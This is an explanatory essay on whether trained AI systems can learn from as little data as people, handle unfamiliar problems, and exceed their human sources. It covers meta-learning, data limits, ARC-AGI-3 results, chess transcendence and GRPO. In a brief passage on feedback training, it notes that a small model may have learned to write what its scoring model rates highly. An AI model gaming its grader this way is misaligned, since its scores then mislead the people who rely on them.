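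This is a good argument against an inborn talent for programming, but a new subject can still suit old biases if its inventors shared them. People invented programming languages and mathematical notation for other people to use, and kept the versions they could learn. For example, "if", "while" and "return" are ordinary English words, and a program's variables behave rather like labelled boxes. Most people also don't find mathematics easy, and schools spend more than ten years teaching it, with mixed results.

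Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose views the LessWrong essay criticises, replied in the comments that the gap remains even in a fair comparison. He said nobody has a general learning algorithm that could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive a real car in 30 hours. If one existed, he argued, self-driving car companies would have used it, because it would have been much easier than what they did. The author answered that a few ideas are still missing but that they need not be exotic. He gave a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of an existing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years is more driving than any teenager gets, but less than a teenager's total experience.

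Both sides think current methods lack something the brain has, and neither thinks machines are unable to have it. Sutskever takes human learning as proof that learning from so little data is possible, although he adds that it may be harder to achieve if neurons do more computing than we think. Evolution explains part of the gap between children and machines, but nobody has measured how much.

### Attempts to learn more from less

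If good inborn biases save data, engineers can try to give a network some. Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths did this by meta-learning, which means training a network to be a good learner. They started with a probability distribution over artificial languages that favoured certain simple patterns, such as repetition and nesting. The procedure then went like this:

1. Draw a language from the distribution and let the network learn it from a few examples.
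2. Measure how well it does on new examples from that language.
3. Adjust the parameters that the network started with, so that the same amount of learning would have worked better.
4. Repeat with many other languages.

The network ended up with starting parameters that encoded the distribution's biases. It could then learn new artificial languages from a handful of examples, while an ordinary network needed far more. When McCoy and Griffiths trained it on several million words of English spoken to children, it did slightly better than an ordinary network. The large benefit on artificial languages and the small one on English suggest that the method works but that these particular biases cover only a little of what makes English learnable.

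The bias can also come from data other than language. The LessWrong essay describes work by Lee and colleagues (2026), who first trained a model on grids of cells that change according to a hidden rule, with a different rule each time. To predict the next state, the model had to work out the rule. After about 160 million tokens of this training, it learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a model that started from scratch. It also did better than a model first trained on 1.6 billion tokens of web text.

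*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) bases its recommendations on more than 30 entries to the challenge's first round. The largest gains in that round and the next came from changes to the network's design and training task. ELC-BERT did better on BLiMP with 10 million words than GPT-2 did with 100 million. Arranging the text from simple to difficult has helped very little. Parents do not do this consistently, so it is unlikely to explain why children need less data.

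*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) examines what developers could achieve with unlimited computing but only 200 million tokens of web text. The usual method, repeating the text and using larger models, soon stopped helping. Models trained on the text too many times began to overfit, meaning they learned its peculiarities and got worse at predicting other text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters also did worse than one with 600 million.

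Two changes helped. The first was much stronger weight decay, which discourages memorisation by shrinking every parameter slightly at each training step. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one, and with it larger models were consistently better. The second was to train several models separately and average their predictions, which helps because each model learns somewhat different patterns from the same text.

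Kim and colleagues extended their curves to estimate the lowest loss that each method could reach. The estimate was 3.43 for a single, infinitely large model with strong weight decay. For an unlimited number of models with 300 million parameters each, it was 3.34, or 3.27 with settings chosen for the group. Using both larger models and more of them lowered the estimate further, and the usual method would need 5.17 times as much data to match that result. Running a group of models takes a lot of computation, but a single model trained to imitate a group of eight kept 83 percent of the benefit.

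The 5.17-fold saving is an estimate for models of infinite size, and the main experiments used far less text than a commercial model does. Kim and colleagues predict that the saving will hold with more data. Even if it multiplied fully with the 8.5-fold saving from an infinitely large network, the total would be only about 44-fold. Some uses show gains larger than 5.17-fold. When they gave an existing model extra training in mathematics, 4 billion tokens with the new method worked better than 73 billion with the standard one.

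Children also get reactions to what they say, whereas a model in pretraining only predicts other people's words. Mayer Martins and colleagues trained a small model on 90 million words, then had it write stories. A larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, marked each story for readability, coherence and creativity, and reinforcement learning made the small model more likely to write stories that got higher marks. After 1 million words of input at this stage, its stories scored higher than those of a model trained on 500 million words without feedback. The team counts this as a saving of 410 million words.

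This figure understates the total data involved. It leaves out the 331,200 stories that the small model wrote for practice and the trillions of tokens used to train the larger model that scored them. The larger model also scored the final comparison, so the small model may partly have learned to write what that model rates highly. After the feedback, a version first trained on 900 million words scored about the same as before on most other language tests, though it got slightly better at keeping track of objects in a story, from 30.3 to 33.1 percent. A model first trained on only 20 million words learned to write longer stories, but they still scored almost nothing. Feedback seems to help when a model has already learned enough language to build on.

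Most of these methods save data by using more computing. That may be a good trade, because Kim and colleagues report that the computing used for pretraining grows fourfold each year while the amount of web text grows by only 3 percent. Estimates differ on how much computing human-like learning would take. Byrnes guesses that with the right algorithm, a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch. The estimate in the LessWrong essay is at least a thousand times higher.

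### Will the text run out?

Unless someone closes the gap, developers will have to keep finding more data. Sutskever says the data for pretraining is "very clearly finite" and that developers will have to change their methods when it runs out. At the growth rates Kim and colleagues give, computing would grow about 1,000-fold in five years, while web text would grow by about 16%.

The best-known estimate is from 2024, when Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI put the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They discounted low-quality text and allowed for training on the rest several times. If training sets kept growing as they had been, they expected developers to be using the whole stock between 2026 and 2032.

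Qwen 3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the central estimate of 300 trillion tokens of public text. Under the scaling law with β at 0.28, using all 300 trillion would remove about 45 percent of the reducible loss that comes from limited data. Halving that loss would take about 430 trillion tokens, and halving it again would take more than 5,000 trillion, well beyond the top of the estimate's range. So with current methods, public text could support roughly one more halving. It is harder to say how much competence would come with it, because the law only predicts loss.

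Developers can make up for some of the shortage by training on the same text more than once, but the benefit is limited. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that going through the same text up to four times is almost as good as having that much new text, and that further passes help less and less. Kim and colleagues found that too many passes do harm unless developers also change the training settings, although the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues implies that extra passes never do. With the better settings, Kim and colleagues' best single models went through the text 8 or 16 times.

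Besides public text, developers can use companies' private documents and pay people to write new material. Patel describes a growing industry in which legal experts write realistic securities filings and consultants write sample market research, along with explanations of how they reached their answers. In reinforcement learning, a model can attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, so one problem with a checkable answer produces far more training data than its text alone. Developers also train on text written by other models, though this has its own difficulties.

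All this is expensive, but developers can spread the cost over every use of the model. Patel says nobody would bother to train a person who had to read all the public code on the internet before becoming a competent programmer. But a model needs this training only once, and then copies can work in millions of places at once. For common kinds of work, a learner that needs 10,000 times as many examples as a person can still be worth training.

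Developers will find the cost harder to recover when a skill has few examples and few customers. A family doctor may see a rare disease twice in a career, and a new employee has to learn how one office works by watching for a few weeks. Developers can't buy a trillion tokens about either. A model may still manage by applying what it learned elsewhere or by learning from a few examples in its input. If it can't, people will keep an advantage in such work until machines learn from less data. The LessWrong essay predicts the same for jobs that change faster than developers can retrain their models.

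## Can a trained system handle what its data did not contain?

A model with no data about a rare disease or a particular office can still cope if it can work out the new case from what it already knows. That is easier for some new cases than for others. The sum 48,317 + 2,906 may not appear anywhere in a model's training data, but it is an example of a familiar kind of problem. A recipe written as a rental contract combines two familiar things that rarely occur together. A computer game whose rules and goal nobody has explained may be a new kind of problem altogether. (The boundaries are blurry, since everything written in English is a combination of familiar letters.)

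### New examples of a familiar kind

Trained systems handle many new examples well, including examples outside the convex hull of their training data, which refutes the claim that a model can only interpolate within that hull. A photograph can be represented as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. If one pixel in a new photograph is brighter than the same pixel in every training photograph, the new one lies outside the hull, because no blend of the training photographs could make that pixel so bright. With thousands of pixels, a photograph can fall outside the hull in many ways. Networks classify the test images in standard collections accurately, even though Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun found in 2021 that almost all of those images lay outside the hull of the training images.

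Which regularity the network has learned matters more. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a network from 2018 that was very good at classifying photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers appeared more often next to malignant lesions in its training data. Photographs from a clinic that put a ruler beside every lesion would expose this mistake, but new photographs from the same source as the training data would not.

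### New combinations of familiar parts

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks had a deeper problem with combinations. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity, and their argument went roughly like this:

1. Human thought is systematic.
2. If thoughts consist of symbols arranged by rules, this is what we should expect, because both thoughts use the same symbols and the same rule.
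3. A neural network can represent one of the thoughts without being able to represent the other, depending on its connections.
4. Neural networks therefore don't explain systematicity, unless they implement a system of symbols, in which case the symbols do the explaining.

Step 3 is true, but it allows for both systematic and unsystematic networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why people are always systematic, and finding a network that happens to be systematic does not explain that. For the question of competence, though, it is enough if training can reliably produce systematic networks.

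In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether neural networks could handle commands that differed systematically from their training data. They created SCAN, a set of about 20,000 simple commands paired with the actions that carry them out, such as "walk twice" with WALK WALK. After training on a random 80 percent of the commands, recurrent networks, a common design for language at the time, got 99.8 percent of the rest right. Lake and Baroni then trained networks on the full range of commands for verbs such as "walk" and "run", but included "jump" only on its own. A person who knew what "walk twice" meant and had just learned "jump" would have no trouble with "jump twice". The networks got at most 1.2 percent of the new "jump" commands right. In another test, on commands that required longer sequences of actions than any in training, they got at most 20.8 percent right.

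By 2023 Lake and Baroni had a network that did much better. It was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with only about 1.4 million parameters. The main change was the training method, a form of meta-learning like the one McCoy and Griffiths used. They trained it on 100,000 small artificial languages. For each one, the network received some phrases with their meanings and had to interpret new phrases. Because words changed meaning from one language to the next, the network could not rely on memorised meanings and had to work out each word from the examples given.

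Lake and Baroni then gave the network and 25 people the same test, in which phrases stand for rows of coloured circles. These are seven of the 14 examples.

| Phrase | Circles |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
| wif | green |
| lug | blue |
| zup | yellow |
| lug fep | blue, blue, blue |
| lug blicket wif | blue, green, blue |
| lug kiki wif | green, blue |

In the new phrase "zup fep kiki lug", "fep" means that the colour before it appears three times, so "zup fep" is three yellow circles. "Kiki" swaps what stands on either side of it, so the blue circle for "lug" comes first and the answer is blue, yellow, yellow, yellow. The examples contain "zup" only on its own, just as SCAN's training data contains "jump" only on its own.

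People answered 80.7 percent of the questions correctly and the network 82.4 percent. Lake and Baroni had deliberately included some typical human mistakes in the training, such as translating every word into exactly one circle, so they were measuring how closely a network could match people rather than how high it could score. Another version, trained for SCAN, got more than 99 percent of the "jump" commands right but none of the longer commands.

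So training can make a network systematic, at least in a small domain. A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn could object that Lake and Baroni had to train the network to be systematic, when this should follow from the system's design. But children also get years of practice with new combinations of familiar words, and nobody knows how systematic they would be without it. The network's failure on longer commands is the more serious limitation. It learned to put new parts into arrangements like the ones it had practised, but not to build bigger ones.

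### Rare tasks and improbable answers

Commercial language models' training data contains far more combinations than Lake and Baroni's network was trained on, but some appear much more often than others. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues predicted that this unevenness would affect the models' accuracy even on tasks with a single right answer.

One task was to decode a simple cipher by moving every letter back a fixed number of places in the alphabet. Moving letters 12 places is no harder than moving them 13, but the 13-place version is more than 100 times as common on the internet, where people use it to hide spoilers. GPT-4 correctly decoded the 13-place version of a sentence about something that had not been planned from the beginning, but it decoded the 12-place version of the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

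The improbable answers in the table are strings of words that hardly anyone would write.

| Task for GPT-4 | Common or probable version | Rare or improbable version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher, by how probable the answer is | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words, by how probable the answer is | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin, by how common the variant is | 42% | 23% |

The explanation, which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) also gives, comes from Bayes' rule:

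P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how likely the answer is to occur as text. If a model decoded perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer, so the second would make no difference. The second factor matters when the model is unsure of its decoding. Suppose a strange but correct sentence fits the message nine times as well as an ordinary but wrong one, and the ordinary one is 1,000 times as common. The ordinary sentence then comes out about 111 times as probable. This bias is useful for correcting misprints but harmful when the right answer is strange.

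In October 2024 the same five researchers tested o1-preview, an early model that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It did much better overall, and it often did no worse on rare versions of a task than on common ones. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 92 percent for the most probable sentences to 47 percent for the least probable.

It is less clear whether the models of 2025 and 2026 still show the effect. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* describes it as a continuing trait, but its figures are for GPT-4. Other tests have found related weaknesses. The Yale Review reports that all the models tested by researchers at Apple did substantially worse on simple arithmetic problems when irrelevant details were added. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five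 of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. The correct total is 190, including the small kiwis. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Hector Zenil of King's College London says that the models he tested did badly once problems of the same type became a little harder, and that some newer models did worse than older ones. He concludes that they patch together things they have seen before. However, he was testing for flawless "superintelligence", and people also do worse as problems get harder.

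Neither of these tests isolates the effect of how common a task is. A model that decodes a message letter by letter, or writes a short program to do it, has little need to guess, so the effect probably matters less for ciphers than it did in 2023. It could easily persist in work that has no fixed procedure.

### Is step-by-step reasoning a mirage?

A long chain of thought (the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer) helps with new problems only if the reasoning carries over to them. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that it mostly doesn't. Outsiders can't inspect all of a commercial model's training data, so the researchers trained models from scratch using only data they had created.

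The data consisted of short strings of letters and two operations. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns ABCD into NOPQ. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns NOPQ into OPQN. The training examples showed the string, the operations to apply and the result of each step. Zhao and colleagues then changed the test in various ways:

- **Operations:** Models got 100 percent of cases exactly right when they had trained on the same combination of operations. With familiar operations in a new combination they got 0.01 percent, and with an operation they had never seen, none.
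- **Length:** Models that had trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five. They tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. They also failed when the number of reasoning steps was one they had not trained on.
- **Format:** Accuracy fell when the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the question. Inserting a symbol did the most damage.

Zhao and colleagues conclude from the mistakes that the models were copying the nearest pattern they knew. When the only combination missing from training was moving the first letter to the end twice, the models always wrote the intermediate step correctly but then almost always gave the wrong answer. Other models were trained only on the alphabet shift followed by the move, then tested on the reverse order. They always wrote the wrong intermediate step but still gave the right answer, because the two operations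 have the same result in either order.

They also give a theorem, which says that with probability at least 1 − δ

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ)/2n)

R_test is the model's average error on new cases, R_train is its average error on the n training examples, and B is the largest possible error. Δ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the training and test distributions differ. The theorem sets a maximum for the error, so it can't show that a model will fail. For a combination that never occurs in training, Δ is 1 and the maximum is at least 2B, twice the largest possible error, even for a model that makes no mistakes. The case for a mirage therefore depends on the experiments.

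The models' small size alone doesn't explain the failures. The smallest had only 62,000 parameters, but Zhao and colleagues also trained models with up to 3 billion parameters and found similar results. They saw the same trends when they fine-tuned two existing models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 14 billion.

A better objection is that the training was narrow. Three combinations of two operations give a model little evidence that operations can be recombined, however many strings they are applied to. Lake and Baroni's small network could handle new combinations because it was trained on 100,000 languages. Zhao and colleagues also trained their models to reproduce worked examples. Developers of commercial reasoning models add reinforcement learning, which can reward any steps that lead to the right answer.

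The gaps were also easy to repair. When the missing combination made up just 0.015 percent of the data in further training, the models quickly learned to apply it in general. Developers can fix a known weakness this way, but they can't prepare examples of situations nobody has foreseen.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

For the AI researcher François Chollet, dealing with the unforeseen is the core of intelligence. In 2019 he defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. Very roughly, each task that the system learns counts for

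difficulty of generalisation / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty measures how far a task differs from what the system has encountered before. A chess program can play as well as a grandmaster and still score low on this measure if it needed millions of games to get there, because its developers in effect supplied the skill through data. Chen and colleagues take the opposite view, that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year.

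Measuring this kind of intelligence requires problems the system has not already seen. GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, according to The Yale Review. Chollet designed his test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), so that memorised answers would be of little use. People make up a separate rule for each puzzle, and the puzzles used for official scores stay off the public internet. In the first two versions, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out what change turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling closed shapes with yellow, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and simple geometry, much like the core knowledge Spelke attributes to infants, so knowing a lot of facts does not help.

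The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of turn-based games without instructions. A player must find out what each action does, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, so a player who tries everything at random scores very low.

### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

The best official scores rose quickly during the year.

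| Month in 2026 | Leading model | Score on the standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that every leading model scored below 1 percent in March. Two newer models were still below 1 percent in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The December figure comes from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results released on 4 December by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests.

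A harness, the software around a model, determines which tools the model can use and what information it keeps between requests, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. Under ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize also tests models with a "provider adapter", which keeps a model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with the adapter and 62.7 percent without it on the same day.

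Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent without this help, so its score is not directly comparable to the 99.9 percent. The help makes a large difference. In July, OpenAI found that two similar settings raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games. Strands Agents claims that Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent with the harness it makes, though this is a developer's claim about its own product.

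The higher score is still relevant to whether trained systems can handle new problems, because the adapter gives the model no information about a game. It only helps the model keep track of what it has already worked out, and human players also remember their reasoning between moves. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7 percent at every level of reasoning effort, including none, while its scores on the standard harness ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent. It therefore seems to have struggled on the standard harness largely because it lost track of long games. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should manage with only its own notes, and it keeps the standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms.

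ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games it solved. It tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort used fewer actions than the human median on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that the model is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real life often lacks.

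### Does practice on similar puzzles count?

Counting actions leaves out experience from before the game, which Chollet's definition includes. A language model has trained on trillions of tokens, and its developers may also have trained it on similar games, since 25 of the ARC-AGI-3 games are public and programmers can write many more. There were signs of such preparation with the older puzzles. In late 2025, the organisers gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think some ARC grids as digits. It reasoned about them using the colours that ARC assigns to those digits, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

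Narrow systems can also score fairly well on ARC. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Nobody would expect such a model to hold a conversation, so a good score on one family of puzzles is weak evidence of general ability.

A model that has practised on similar games still has to discover the rules of each hidden game, so its success is not memorisation. But the practice makes each hidden game more like a new example of a familiar kind, so success gives us less reason to expect that the model will cope with something quite different, such as an unfamiliar workplace. The human players had probably played other games before, but few of them can have practised on thousands designed to resemble the test.

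A test's earliest scores are better evidence of how models handle new kinds of problem, because developers have not yet had time to prepare. Models' first scores on ARC-AGI-3 were very low, although the standard harness may have understated their ability. The rise to 81.2 percent in nine months shows that learned systems can do such tasks. It is less clear how much the models adapted during play and how much their developers adapted them between releases. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require inventing new ideas, in early 2027, and its first scores will again show how models perform before developers have had time to prepare.

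### People also struggle with unfamiliar problems

The No Free Lunch theorem implies that no learner can do well on every possible kind of new problem, and people often fail to apply what they know to a problem that looks different. In one puzzle, a doctor has to destroy a tumour with rays. A ray strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in its path, and a weaker one would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. About one person in ten thinks of it. In the early 1980s, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had people read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. Only about three in ten then solved the puzzle. When the experimenters mentioned that the story might help, about three-quarters did.

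People's reasoning, rather like GPT-4's decoding, depends on how familiar the material is. In a standard logic puzzle, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the rule is that a card with a vowel must have an even number on its back. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the solver has to say which to turn over to check the rule. The answer is A and 7, but most people get it wrong. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students in Florida a version with the same structure, in which anyone drinking beer had to be over 19. Nearly three-quarters solved it, while almost none solved the abstract version.

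Irrelevant numbers confuse children too. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told primary school pupils that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship and asked how old the captain was. Of the 97 children, 76 calculated an age from the numbers of animals.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, go further and deny that human intelligence is general. They argue that people adapt well only within the range of tasks that mattered for survival. In their view, Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player ever, seems good at chess only because other people are so bad at it. An ordinary computer can beat him. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, objects that the brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited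 memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Human adaptability has limits, but chess is an odd example of them. Evolution did not prepare anyone for chess, yet millions of people have learned to play it reasonably well. To match human competence, a machine has to adapt about as well as people do, which is a much lower standard than adapting to everything. Even on ARC-AGI-3, where people can solve every game, OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored only 48 percent on the public set. OpenAI had an interest in a low human score because it was defending its own model's 38.3 percent at the time.

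But people's failures are often easier to predict than those of AI systems. An adult who can decode a message by moving letters back 13 places can also do it with 12. The Yale Review points out that a person's skill at one task is often a good guide to their skill at similar ones, while AI systems can do very well on one problem and fail on another that looks much the same. Employers who test a model on a sample of the work therefore learn less about how it will handle the rest than they would by testing a person the same way.

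## Can a system trained on human work exceed it?

A trained system that can handle new problems might still solve them no better than the people it learned from. The usual argument for this limit is that developers train a language model to copy human writing, so at best it could become a perfect copy, mistakes included. That argument misdescribes pretraining, and developers no longer rely on pretraining alone.

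### Predicting text and writing it

A doctor who writes that a confused patient's ammonia is normal can copy the test result, but a model predicting the word "normal" has only the symptoms to go on. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that this makes the model's task harder than the doctor's. A model that was better at diagnosis would make better predictions.

The model's loss keeps falling as its diagnoses improve, even beyond the human level. Suppose half of the reports say "elevated" and half say "normal", and the model gives the word it predicts a probability equal to how often its predictions are right.

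| How often the model's preferred word is right | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.33 |
| 99% | 0.06 |

If the best doctors could get 80 percent of diagnoses right from the symptoms alone, gradient descent would still favour any change that raised the model's accuracy to 90 percent.

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) gives an arithmetic example of text that is harder to predict than to write. The internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Writing the line "8633, 89, 97" takes one multiplication, but predicting it from left to right requires factoring 8,633. Yudkowsky also notes that scientific papers report results their authors could not have predicted, and that people spend hours or days writing text that a model has to predict word by word with little time to compute.

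The same example shows the limits of his argument. Nobody knows how to factor a product of primes with several hundred digits each in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer, so training on such lists is unlikely to produce a model that can. The argument establishes that the training objective sets no cap at the human level, but not that gradient descent will find the improvements or that a given network could carry them out. Some commenters on the post accepted that there is no cap but objected to its claim that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". They pointed out that what a system achieves depends on its design and resources, and that one can infer little about either from a perfect score on the task.

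Another page of the book's supplement, *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, separates the two questions with an example from astronomy. Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets in the late 1500s, and Johannes Kepler used his records to work out the laws of planetary motion. A model that had to predict each entry in Brahe's journal would do better if it discovered those laws, even though Brahe never did.

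It is uncertain whether a real network would discover them. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it learned to predict the planets' next positions accurately. But when they trained it further to calculate the force on each planet, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravitation. It had apparently learned rules of thumb that worked for the orbits in its data.

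A model may also be able to work out more than it writes. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who can predict a person's mistakes well enough to play that person, without being as prone to error herself. But a model that only continues human text will write the mistakes too, because it has learned to expect them. Developers need some way to get the model to write any better answers it can work out.

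### How averaging removes individual mistakes

Combining many people's judgements can give a better answer than any one of them would. Suppose that eleven advisers answer a yes/no question independently, and that each is right 60 percent of the time. The majority is right if at least six of them are, and the probability of that is

462 × 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁵ + 330 × 0.6⁷ × 0.4⁴ + … + 0.6¹¹ ≈ 0.75

There are 462 ways to choose which six advisers are right and 330 ways to choose which seven are. With 101 advisers, the majority would be right about 98 percent of the time.

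This works only if the advisers are better than chance and make different mistakes. If each were right 40 percent of the time, a majority of eleven would be right only about 25 percent of the time. And if they had all learned from the same faulty textbook, they would all give the same wrong answer.

Training a model on many people's work can produce a similar vote, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed with chess in *Transcendence*. They started with about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained three models, each only on games by players rated up to a set limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the written record of a game without being given the board or the rules.

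A model trained to predict players' moves learns how often they choose each one. Under simplifying assumptions, Zhang and colleagues proved that a model that picks moves in those proportions cannot outplay the best of the players. To do better, it has to favour the most popular moves, and developers can make it do so by lowering a setting called temperature.

Suppose 40 percent of players find the best move in some position and the rest are split evenly among four blunders. At a temperature of 1, the program plays the best move 40 percent of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales them to sum to 1, which raises the figure to 64 percent. At a temperature close to zero, the program plays the best move almost every time.

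At a sampling temperature of 0.001, the chess models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. Most of the gain came from a few positions in each game. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder, and low-temperature sampling acts like a majority vote among them, which removes blunders that most players would avoid.

The third model did not surpass the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players differ less from each other. They suggest that someone rated 1000 may play like a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, but that random mistakes don't account for the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000. In common positions, the moves of players rated up to 1500 did vary less.

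Averaging can also combine different kinds of expertise. Zhang and colleagues proved, again under simplifying assumptions, that if each expert is good at only some cases, a model trained on all the experts can outperform each of them. But averaging cannot produce a move that hardly anyone would consider, and Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. A rating of 1500 is also modest, since Lichess gives it to new players.

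### Learning from its own attempts

To go further, a system needs information about what works that does not come from people's choices. In a game, the rules can supply it. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had first learned from a large collection of human games. Sceptics could therefore say that it was only a more consistent version of its human teachers. In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games at all. Its training repeated this cycle:

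1. A neural network looks at a position, gives each possible move a probability, and estimates who will win.
2. A search program uses these numbers to explore how the game might continue, and arrives at better probabilities for the moves.
3. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training moves the network's probabilities closer to those from the search, and its estimates closer to the actual result.

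AlphaGo Zero began by playing random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. It had rediscovered opening sequences that people had developed over centuries, and it favored some that were new to human players.

Go suits this method unusually well because a computer can play millions of games, every legal move is known, and nobody can dispute who won. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that science and engineering would be much harder to work out from scratch.

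Developers use a related method to train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. They start with a pretrained model, which already knows a lot from human text. One common version works like this:

1. Give the model a problem, such as a mathematics question with a known answer or a programming task with tests.
2. Have it write several solutions, say eight.
3. Run a checking program that gives a solution 1 point if the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 points otherwise.
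4. Subtract the average score of the eight from each solution's score. If two are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones get 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
5. Adjust the parameters to make the solutions with positive numbers more probable and those with negative numbers less probable.
6. Repeat with other problems.

This is a simplified form of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the standard algorithm for such training. The Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO in 2025 to train R1-Zero without worked solutions to copy. The model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from about 16 percent to more than 70 percent.

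The checker doesn't compare the solution with what a person would have written, so a method no one has used before earns the same point as a familiar one. A solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning also earns the point. If all eight solutions are wrong, every number in step 4 is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

### What happens without a checker

Training a model on its own output can also make it worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this model collapse in a 2024 *Nature* paper. They trained a language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

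One cause is that rare words and facts disappear. Suppose one word in a thousand is "oboe", and each model trains on 1,000 words written by the previous one. The chance that "oboe" is missing from that sample is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If it is missing, the next model never learns the word, and neither do later models. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain much rarer words and facts.

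Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that collapse happens because developers throw away the original data. They calculated that, in a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each trains only on the output of the one before, so it is ten times as large after ten generations as after one. If developers keep the original data and add each generation's output to it, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its first value. Their experiments with language models and image generators also showed no collapse when the data accumulated. Shumailov and colleagues had themselves found much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original data.

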